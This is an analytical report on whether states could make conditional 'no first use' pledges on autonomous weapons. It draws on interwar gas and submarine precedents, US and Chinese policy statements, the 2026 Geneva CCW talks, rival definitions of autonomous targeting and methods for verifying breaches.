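| Each side can retaliate in a way the other fears | Gas held in Europe but not in Ethiopia or China; joint ratification goes with more tit-for-tat | Strong |
| The limit costs both sides about the same | Germany had most to gain from breaking the submarine rules; Japan rejected the naval ratios | Strong |
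| Few people are able to commit a breach | Compliance was best on gas and worst on civilians; a single captain sank the *Athenia* | Strong |
| The services concerned do not want the weapon | British and German handling of gas incidents; the American submarine order of 1941 is a counterexample | Strong for accidents, weak for deliberate decisions |
| Both sides have joined the same treaty | Goes with restraint from 1899 to 1991, but willing states may simply be the ones that join; the submarine rules failed anyway | Weak |
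| The limit is precise | Quarrels over what counted as a merchant ship; but disputes over what counted as gas did no harm, and Germany wanted to escape the submarine rules in any case | Weak |
| The public regards the weapon as shameful | Mattered in Washington on gas; the same stigma did not save the submarine or bombing pledges | Weak |
| The pledge has survived the opening weeks of the war | Most violations come early; the British bombing pledge failed after eight months | Weak |

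## What states have promised about autonomous targeting

No major military power has publicly promised to refrain from using autonomous weapons as long as its rivals do the same. Governments have issued internal rules, voluntary principles and treaty proposals, and a few officials have said what might happen if an enemy used such weapons first. Most of these statements set some kind of limit, but they do not specify what would end it or what the state could then do.

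| Statement | Binding? | Depends on what rivals do? | Limits building or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2012, revised 2023 | On the Pentagon's own staff, with waivers | No | Both, through reviews and a duty of human judgment, but without a ban |
| Remarks by Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary, 2016 | No | Loosely | Both |
| China's support for a ban, 2018 | No | Only in that a treaty would bind others too | Use |
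| British defence policy, 2022 | No | No | Mainly use |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | No | Both, through good practice |
| US-China statement, 2024 | No | No | Use of nuclear weapons only |
| US Senate committee's draft, 2026 | Only if Congress enacts it | No | Both |
| Geneva negotiating mandate, 2026 | States will decide later | Undecided | Undecided |

### The American directive

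The American directive is the most detailed of these rules. Apart from the senior reviews, it mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not ban any weapon.

The Congressional Research Service explains that this duty requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not control of it by hand. It cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander could probably satisfy the duty by sending a hundred drones approved by senior officials into a valley believed to hold only enemy tanks, even though no person had selected any individual tank.

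American officials have often described the rule as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that a human had to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In 2026 a defence official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A rival who believed such descriptions would see an attack the directive permits as a broken promise.

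The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". This exception depends on American need, not on anything an enemy has done. Congress has required the Pentagon to report each waiver to congressional committees, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say publicly which weapons had gone through the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

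Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called its directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The bigger problem for a conditional pledge is that a rival cannot tell which weapons, if any, the rule has held back.

### The order to rewrite it

President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive, but by early December the Pentagon had not published a revision of the 2023 text. The memorandum also calls for an annual review of the directive and a classified annex. CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual revision may suit a fast-moving technology, but it would make the directive a poor basis for a promise to another country, because the limit could change every year.

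The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) suggests what the revision might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which fits a person supervising a weapon better than a person choosing its targets. It does not require human approval of each attack.

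Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the speed of the rewrite in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, which might cost the United States its bases in allied countries. Such manipulation could also undermine a pledge. Germany blamed the enemy for its own mistake at Freiburg, but a government that could fool an enemy drone could cause a real attack by the other side and then declare itself released from its pledge.

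Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the Pentagon had already approved a new joint targeting doctrine, its manual for choosing targets, in April without announcing it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, relays the reported wording, which describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from systems with a human in the loop. The Pentagon has not released the text, and one phrase is not enough to tell whether such systems are authorised now or only expected. The manual reportedly also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

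In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put parts of the directive into law through the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the committee's draft would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and none of the provisions Liang describes depends on what other countries do. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

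The administration has resisted limits set by others. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. CBS News reported that by March the company was suing the government.

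### Statements close to "only if they do it first"

The best-known statement of this kind came from Robert Work on 30 March 2016, at a public event held by the Washington Post. He said that the United States would not hand "lethal authority" over to machines. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports that he made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare.

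AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), a news agency report of the same event, includes the condition. Work said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that as the competition unfolded "we will have to make decisions on how we best can compete".

This condition is very loose compared with the pledges of 1939. The trigger is a rival's willingness to delegate rather than an attack, and outsiders cannot observe willingness as they might observe an attack. The release says only that the United States would have decisions to make, not that it would build or use autonomous weapons. Work also asked nothing of Russia or China, so neither had an offer to accept. His remarks are closer to a unilateral moratorium with a warning attached than to a conditional restraint pledge.

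Work may already have thought the condition was nearly met. In December 2015 he had told a conference that China was investing heavily in robotics and that Russia was preparing all-robot fighting units, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015). In 2017 he still said "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit", but added that this was the policy "at this time" (Breaking Defense, 2017).

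Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, went further in August 2016. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) quotes him on an Israeli tank that detected incoming fire and aimed its gun automatically, then waited for a person to shoot. Kendall said that automating the shot would be trivial, that "others are going to do it", and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't". Army leaders objected the same day, and a Pentagon spokesman said that Kendall had never suggested changing American policy. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the dilemma as a line and asked, "who wants to cross it first?"

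Later American statements still depend on what rivals do, but they promise much less restraint. The Congressional Research Service summarizes senior officials as saying that the United States "may be compelled to develop the systems" if its competitors choose to do so. A rival would meet this condition by deciding to develop the weapons, even if it never used them. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS in 2026 that American policy had to take account of adversaries because "we're going to have to be able to respond" to what they bring to battle.

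Trump's memorandum states as fact what Work had raised as a possibility. It says that America's competitors have developed and deployed sophisticated autonomous technologies, "employing them with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but names no country, weapon or incident. The memorandum gives this as a reason to adopt AI faster. The administration did not need to invoke a release, since no American promise prevented faster adoption.

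Other governments have said less about reciprocity. A 2022 British defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, regardless of how an enemy behaves. Russia and Israel have argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough. In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned the use of gas but let states keep it. However, China defines fully autonomous lethal weapons so narrowly that its ban would cover few real weapons, if any.

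### The nuclear statement and the Political Declaration

When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made the promise conditional, and a condition would have made little sense, since a government gains no obvious advantage from letting a machine start a nuclear war just because its enemy has.

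The promise is easy to make for that reason, and it is a weak precedent for drones, where delegating to machines can win battles. It also covers only the final decision, so a country could keep it while software detected the incoming missiles, estimated their number and recommended a reply, all within the few minutes a president has to decide. Nobody outside either government can check whether the promise is being kept.

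The American side of it rests on less written policy than in 2024. Biden's national security memorandum on AI came with a framework that forbade removing humans from the steps critical to a nuclear launch decision. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The Senate committee's draft would restore a ban by law, forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets.

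The US State Department's November 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general but includes no promise about which weapons states will build. Endorsing states say they will test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not, so it is not evidence of restraint by the two countries that most worry American planners.

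### Geneva, November 2026

The only negotiations that include all the major military powers take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

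The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Euronews reported in *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) that the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV urged the delegates to agree on stricter rules. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

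The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous technology. On 21 November the conference settled on a compromise, under which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument". The states will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting ends.

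Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now write a text, which the talks had never produced, but Russia and the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

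A binding protocol would be partly reciprocal even if its drafters included no reciprocity clause. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a protocol binds its parties toward one another, and toward an outsider only if that outsider accepts and applies it. This avoids the weakness of a general participation clause, but the United States would have no obligations to Russia under the protocol if Russia stayed out. Article 7 also has no provision for an enemy that accepts the protocol and then breaks it, which is the situation the first-use reservations on gas were meant to cover.

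### Whether the condition has already been met

If a state's pledge ends when a rival first makes an autonomous attack, it matters whether such an attack has already happened. Under a literal reading of the American definition of an autonomous weapon, the first use was decades ago. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy could hunt radars in the 1990s. A pledge that counted such weapons would already have released every state, and the United States would be among the first to have violated it.

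The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on newer weapons. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have a strong reason to let software finish an attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia by lorry and attacked bombers on their airfields. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones and that software took over if the signal dropped. People had chosen the bombers in advance, so the operation was closer to semi-autonomous attack than to autonomous targeting.

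A drone chooses its own target only if it loses its signal before it starts looking for one. Neither the soldier under attack nor a neutral observer with a radio receiver could tell this from a drone attacking a target its pilot had already chosen.

Wondrasek's blog repeats a report that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a small drone swarm cut its communications and then selected and struck targets without human input. Ukraine denies fielding such systems, and Wondrasek concludes that nobody has publicly confirmed a fully autonomous lethal attack. The blog is a weak source for the event, and Ukraine has reason to deny it. Russia's V2U drone remains the stronger case, though much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy.

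In the Iran war of 2026, American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command had it by March. Maven recommends targets, and the Pentagon says people made the decisions. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgment remained central to targeting.

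If that is right, the Iran campaign did not involve autonomous targeting. The speed still raises a doubt, because a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though planners had presumably prepared many of them before the war and many people could work in parallel. One strike in the first days hit a girls' school that, according to NOTUS, the Americans had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither the number of strikes nor the Pentagon's assurances show how long anyone spent checking each strike, and an enemy would have no reason to accept the distinction between people approving a machine's choice and choosing the target themselves.

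Whether "they" have already done it first therefore varies with the wording of the trigger:

| Possible trigger | Already met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is readier to delegate decisions to machines | Yes, according to the White House | An assertion without named examples, though the V2U fits it |
| A rival has a weapon able to select and attack targets by itself | Yes | The Harpy and ship-defence guns, which several countries own |
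| A rival has used such a weapon against troops or vehicles with no operator in contact | Probably, but nobody has proved it | The Kargu-2 in Libya and the V2U in Ukraine |
| A rival lets software recommend targets for people to approve | Yes, and the United States does it too | Maven in Iran |

The United States, meanwhile, is pursuing autonomous systems without waiting for an enemy's breach. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for them in 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* that he drew the lesson from Ukraine that the military needs a system built to adapt quickly. He did not present the command as a reply to an enemy's breach.

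Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The armed services are also creating careers for specialists in robotics. On Legro's account of the Second World War, a service tends to break limits on the weapon it prizes, and officers who have spent their careers on autonomous weapons would be advising a president on whether an ambiguous drone attack had released the United States from a pledge.

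## Which definition of autonomous targeting a pledge could use

Whether an ambiguous drone attack released a president from a pledge would depend on how the pledge defined autonomous targeting. The interwar governments handled definitions badly. They left "merchant ship" undefined, and Britain kept its definition of a military objective secret from the enemy that was supposed to respect it.

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have proposed at least six definitions of autonomous targeting, mostly for use in a treaty or a weapons review. A conditional pledge needs one that lets an enemy recognise autonomous targeting during a war, which is harder to find.

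### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how enemies can settle on a limit without discussing it. He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. Enemies who cannot talk freely likewise tend to settle on limits that stand out, such as a river or a whole class of weapon.

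Gas was one of Schelling's examples. The two sides in the Second World War could have allowed gas against soldiers only, by defenders only, or after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, but they all raise questions about how much gas, where and when. Both sides could understand "no gas" without settling those questions, but neither could have guessed which of the more limited rules the other had in mind.

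This explains where enemies are likely to stop, but not why they would want to. In August 1940 the limit on bombing the other side's capital was about as conspicuous as a limit can be, and it collapsed within two weeks of a navigation error. Schelling's argument and the wartime record together suggest three tests for a definition:

- Can the enemy see whether a strike kept to the line? A doctor on either side can recognise mustard burns. A rule allowing gas only to defenders would have required the two sides to agree on who was defending.
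- Does obeying the line cost little in battle? Most armies thought they gave up little by not using gas, while the submarine rules took away surprise and the ability to dive.
- Does an accident leave the line intact? After the mustard mine at Jaslo, both sides could go back to using no gas at all. If the limit had been a hundred gas shells a month, somebody who fired 120 by mistake would have suggested a new limit of 120.

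### Any weapon that selects its own targets

The widest pledge would forbid every weapon that selects and engages a target without further human action. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, compares the American definition with those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the CCW's expert group, and all three depend on who or what selects the target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be. A mine arguably fits this description, but the Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive.

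The newest wording is in paragraph 25 of a report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the paragraph. It covers any weapon or group of weapons, together with the technology "operating together" with them, that can identify a target, select it and attack it, with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

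Before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegates were to read this paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and let it decide which ones to attack, but not if they have picked out a particular formation themselves. The American directive makes the same distinction, so neither settles the case of the tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

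A ministry can apply a test of capability to its own weapons because it has the software, but an enemy sees only a drone and an explosion. The Altius would probably count as autonomous under paragraph 25 even if its crew approved every strike, so a pledge not to use autonomous weapons would bar the drone altogether. The enemy would then not have to guess the crew's orders, but it would have to know what the software could do, which an update could change overnight.

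Sari sees a further problem in the words "operating together". The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which left out equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. If Sari is right, neither side could list in advance the equipment it had promised not to use.

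This line would also be a serious disadvantage in battle, because navies would lose automatic missile defence and armies would lose one answer to jamming. Accidental crossings hardly matter, since governments crossed the line deliberately decades ago and there is no record of non-use to restore.

### A person's approval for every strike

A government could instead promise that a person will approve each strike. This is stricter than paragraph 25, under which a commander may select a formation of tanks and leave the weapon to attack them one after another. Soldiers would find the promise easy to understand, and someone would always be accountable for an attack.

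The Geneva text requires human control and judgment but not approval of each strike, and delegations disagree about what it does require. Türkiye, home of the company that makes the Kargu-2, stated on the record that these words do not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia told a meeting the following week that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. If a pledge promised only "human control", each side could judge itself by a looser standard than it applied to its enemy.

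An operator approves a strike on a screen far from the target, so the enemy cannot see the approval. Requiring approval is a bigger handicap where jamming is heavy, because the drone may never receive it over the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine have partly solved this by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam, but the fibre limits their range and can snag or break.

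Requiring a pilot to approve each target leaves a pledge vulnerable to accidents, which is a serious weakness. If the link fails after a drone has started searching but before its pilot has approved a target, the drone has to give up the attack or its owner breaks the pledge. Commanders would be under constant pressure to let the drone continue.

### Weapons that target people

ICRC (2022) recommends ruling out the use of autonomous weapons "to target human beings". The March 2026 wording, in ICRC (2026), covers weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", so a general-purpose drone would break the rule if its owner set it to hunt infantry. Because of the word "directly", the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover a weapon that looks for and attacks tanks, even though it will kill their crews and is therefore lethal under paragraph 25.

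The September text contains no such ban. In a working paper written just before the final session, ICRC (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but listed this omission among its critical gaps. Acheson (2026), a disarmament campaigner, reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants had asked for the ban in January.

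This line is the closest of the six to "no gas". It sets no numerical limit, and an enemy can see part of the evidence it would need to identify a breach. A drone that dives on three soldiers in an open field was aimed at people, whatever its owner claims. But the enemy cannot see whether a pilot aimed it. Any line that permits piloted attacks has this weakness. Piloted drones already hunt individual soldiers in Ukraine every day, so a breach would be hidden among thousands of permitted attacks that look the same.

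The military disadvantage falls between the extremes. An army that kept the pledge could still use autonomous weapons against vehicles, radars, missiles and other drones, and could still attack infantry with pilots at the controls. But infantry hold ground, so an army short of pilots would be weaker without autonomous attacks on them. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 is a discouraging comparison. It similarly bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, but not mines designed for vehicles. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because Russia had never joined. A conditional pledge would at least not have bound them while Russia stayed out.

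An accident would probably not change a limit that lets software target vehicles but not people. A drone sent after a truck may kill a soldier standing beside it, but the wrecked truck would support the owner's claim that the truck was the target. Even if the software had mistaken a man for a vehicle, both sides would still know what the limit was.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The ICRC's other proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The concern is justified, because such a weapon may hit targets its user did not intend.

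A definition based on predictability would constrain armies little, since no commander wants an unpredictable weapon. The American directive already requires technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Yet the September text of the UN talks lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. By the chair's account, the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

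A rule against weapons that their owners do not sufficiently understand would work badly as the trigger of a pledge. An enemy cannot see how well an owner understands a weapon, and the owner may not know either. "Sufficiently" also leaves room for argument about every system that uses machine learning. The worst problem is that an accident would count as evidence of a breach. If a drone struck a bus, the owner could deny intent by calling the strike an unforeseen malfunction, but that would come close to admitting that it had used an unpredictable weapon. A government that had made an honest mistake would therefore have a reason to lie about it.

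### Limits on area, time and type of target

The ICRC proposes limits on the autonomous weapons it would not ban. These would restrict the type of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation, and would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. The ICRC's earlier position suggested confining the weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. That would exclude objects such as bridges, which become targets only because of how an army uses them. A draft of the Geneva text listed similar limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

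Limits like these would change fairly little. The American directive already requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get further input.

But most of them are like a rule allowing "some gas" rather than none. If one side lets its drones search for thirty minutes over ten square kilometres, the other side has no particular reason to choose the same numbers, and nobody who finds a wreck could tell whether the drone had been searching for twenty minutes or two hours. Such limits are also easy to move, as Germany moved its zone for attacking darkened ships in October 1939.

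A few limits of this kind are easy to recognize. Schelling noted that the Yalu river, the border with China, served as a limit in the Korean War without anyone having to negotiate it. A coastline could do the same for a pledge to use autonomous weapons only at sea, since a strike fifty kilometres inland could not be a small overshoot. Limiting them to a state's own territory would be equally simple, except in a war over who owns that territory.

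### Nuclear launch

The sixth line, from the US Senate committee's draft, would keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to Liang.

Machines have had a part in nuclear warning for decades, so existing practice would already violate a pledge of "no machine role" but not one of "no machine decision." A false warning would not violate the second pledge either, as long as people decided how to respond. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a mass Soviet attack, and officers established within minutes that there was no attack.

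States give up almost nothing by keeping to this line, so it does not need the visibility that the others do. It also restricts no conventional weapons.

### Four hard cases

A ship's automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, shoots down incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Paragraph 25 requires loss of life, and under the chair's reading a weapon meets that requirement if it is capable of killing. The gun is therefore covered, because it can also hit an aircraft with a pilot in it. A pledge could sensibly exempt weapons that fire only at uncrewed munitions, though mistakes would still kill people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crewmen, after its software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar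 missile.

A loitering munition that hunts radars, such as the Harpy, selects its own target by any of the definitions. The ICRC's ban would not cover it because it looks for radar signals rather than people, even though the radar's operators may die. The ICRC's limits would allow its use over a front line but not over a town.

A drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts the link is harder to classify, because a person selected the target only if the pilot locked on before the signal failed. Paragraph 25 may count the drone as autonomous either way, because it could act alone even before the link was cut.

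None of the six definitions covers strikes that an officer approves from a machine-made list within seconds, because a person still approves each one. An officer who clears sixty targets in ten minutes spends ten seconds on each. The Patriot crew of 2003 also had very little time, and they accepted the computer's output.

| Line | Ship's missile defence | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that finishes after losing its link | Machine-made list approved in seconds |
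|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon that selects its own targets | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it chose the target; under paragraph 25, perhaps always | Allowed |
| A person approves every strike | Forbidden in automatic mode | Forbidden | Allowed if the pilot had approved the target | Allowed |
| No targeting of people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed against vehicles; forbidden if it chose a person | Allowed |
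| No unpredictable weapons | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Open to dispute | Probably allowed |
| Limits on area, time and target | Allowed | Allowed away from civilians | Allowed inside the limits | Not covered |
| No machine decision on nuclear launch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The definition that CSIS recommends would come closest to covering the last case, because it includes command software that can itself select and engage targets. It would still not cover software that waits for a person to click to approve each target. A pledge could set a minimum time for each approval, but that would be another number that no enemy could check.

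### Broad and narrow definitions

*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) names the definition of these weapons as one of the main disagreements in Geneva. The consensus of September 2026 did not settle the disagreement, because the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation and Türkiye stressed that the paragraph leaves future understandings open.

Those who want a broad definition fear that states will design weapons to fall outside a narrow one. In the debate on 31 August, according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted the wording "broader rather than too narrow" and noted the worry that exempting fire-and-forget missiles would narrow the definition. In January some observers had objected to adding the word "identify" to "select and engage". They presumably feared that a state could have a person do the identifying, perhaps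 by declaring every vehicle in a valley hostile, and then deny that the weapon was autonomous.

China's 2018 position paper listed five features of a fully autonomous lethal weapon: it kills, it acts without people throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it strikes indiscriminately, and it learns beyond what its makers expected. A drone that an operator could stop after launch would fall outside this definition. Any government could therefore keep a pledge based on it while deploying nearly everything that worries its neighbours.

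The case for a narrower definition starts from the weapons already in service. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new and that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI beyond the older, more bounded systems. The group does not ask for a loose rule. But a pledge broad enough to cover the Phalanx and the Harpy would restrain nobody, because the event that would release states from it has already happened.

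A broad definition also causes more false alarms, because more incidents fall near its boundary. Suppose that a hundred attacks a month are doubtful under a broad definition and five under a narrow one, and that a government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly judging any doubtful attack a breach. The chance of a year without a false alarm is then about 30% under the broad definition and about 94% under the narrow one. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be wide for any similar ratio.

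A narrow definition covers fewer uses, so it loses some of the value of restraint. An army that promised not to let software target people could still let it choose every vehicle, gun and radar on a front. Each new use that the pledge barely allowed would also make the next one look like a smaller step, much as the German navy withdrew protection from one kind of ship after another in 1939.

A pledge could get some of the benefits of both broad and narrow definitions by defining autonomous weapons broadly, forbidding only a few of them, and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch praised the draft Geneva text for this structure. The parties could use the broad definition to decide which weapons to discuss and test, but only an attack with a forbidden weapon would release them from the pledge. They could still complain about a doubtful strike on a truck, but would remain bound.

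The Geneva talks may not produce such a structure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last hours of the November conference, when Russia reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the phrase was no longer in the mandate.

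## How a breach could be verified

Two governments that agreed on a definition of autonomous targeting would still need a way to check whether the other was keeping to it. Governments in the 1930s could understate a battleship's weight, but an attaché on the quay could estimate its length and beam. Nobody can tell from outside whether a drone chooses its own targets. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the same aircraft can attack either way and that only its control software differs. Even if inspectors read that software and found nothing wrong, the army could load another version onto thousands of drones the night after they left.

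Cold War inspectors could sometimes solve a similar problem with physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems, and research on the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

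Governments could avoid the problem by banning every armed drone, whatever its software. Inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts, and Altmann thinks this would be the best solution for verification. But around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A narrower ban on small armed drones would be almost as easy to check, but it would also prohibit the piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine rely on.

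A pledge that allows piloted drones therefore needs other evidence. The table lists six ways of getting it. The lags are rough estimates, except the one for sealed logs, which comes from Altmann.

| Method | What it can show | Detection lag | Easiest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behaviour | An attack was too fast or too complex for people to have approved each strike | Hours to days | Slow the software down |
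| Examination of wreckage | The weapon could have chosen its own target | Days to weeks | Encrypt or erase its memory |
| Sealed logs of human approval | A person approved a particular strike | Months, up to about a year | Use unregistered drones |
| Inspection of test ranges and command posts | An army is developing autonomous attack or has too few operators to avoid it | Months to years | Test elsewhere, or change the software afterwards |
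| Declarations and demonstrations | What the owner says the weapon does | None, but the owner chooses what to show | Demonstrate one version and deploy another |
| Joint inquiry into an incident | What happened, including whether it was an accident | Weeks to months | Refuse access |

### Behaviour and wreckage

Altmann suggests that two clues to a breach are reactions that seem too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. If sixty drones hit sixty moving trucks on different roads within half a minute, the owner would have needed about sixty pilots if people had been controlling them, and sixty video links that the defender's receivers might have picked up.

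Jamming can provide a better clue, because the defender knows when its own jammer started. Suppose the jammer cuts a drone's link at noon and the drone hits a truck that left its garage at 12:05. The pilot cannot have selected that truck before losing contact. But the defender has to be sure the link was cut, because the drone may have been using a frequency the jammer missed or trailing an optical fibre.

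A fast attack can also comply with the pledge. A swarm that hits thirty parked aircraft at once may be following a target list that people drew up weeks earlier. A cheating state can imitate human speed by making its software wait twenty seconds before each strike, although it then loses some of the advantage of cheating.

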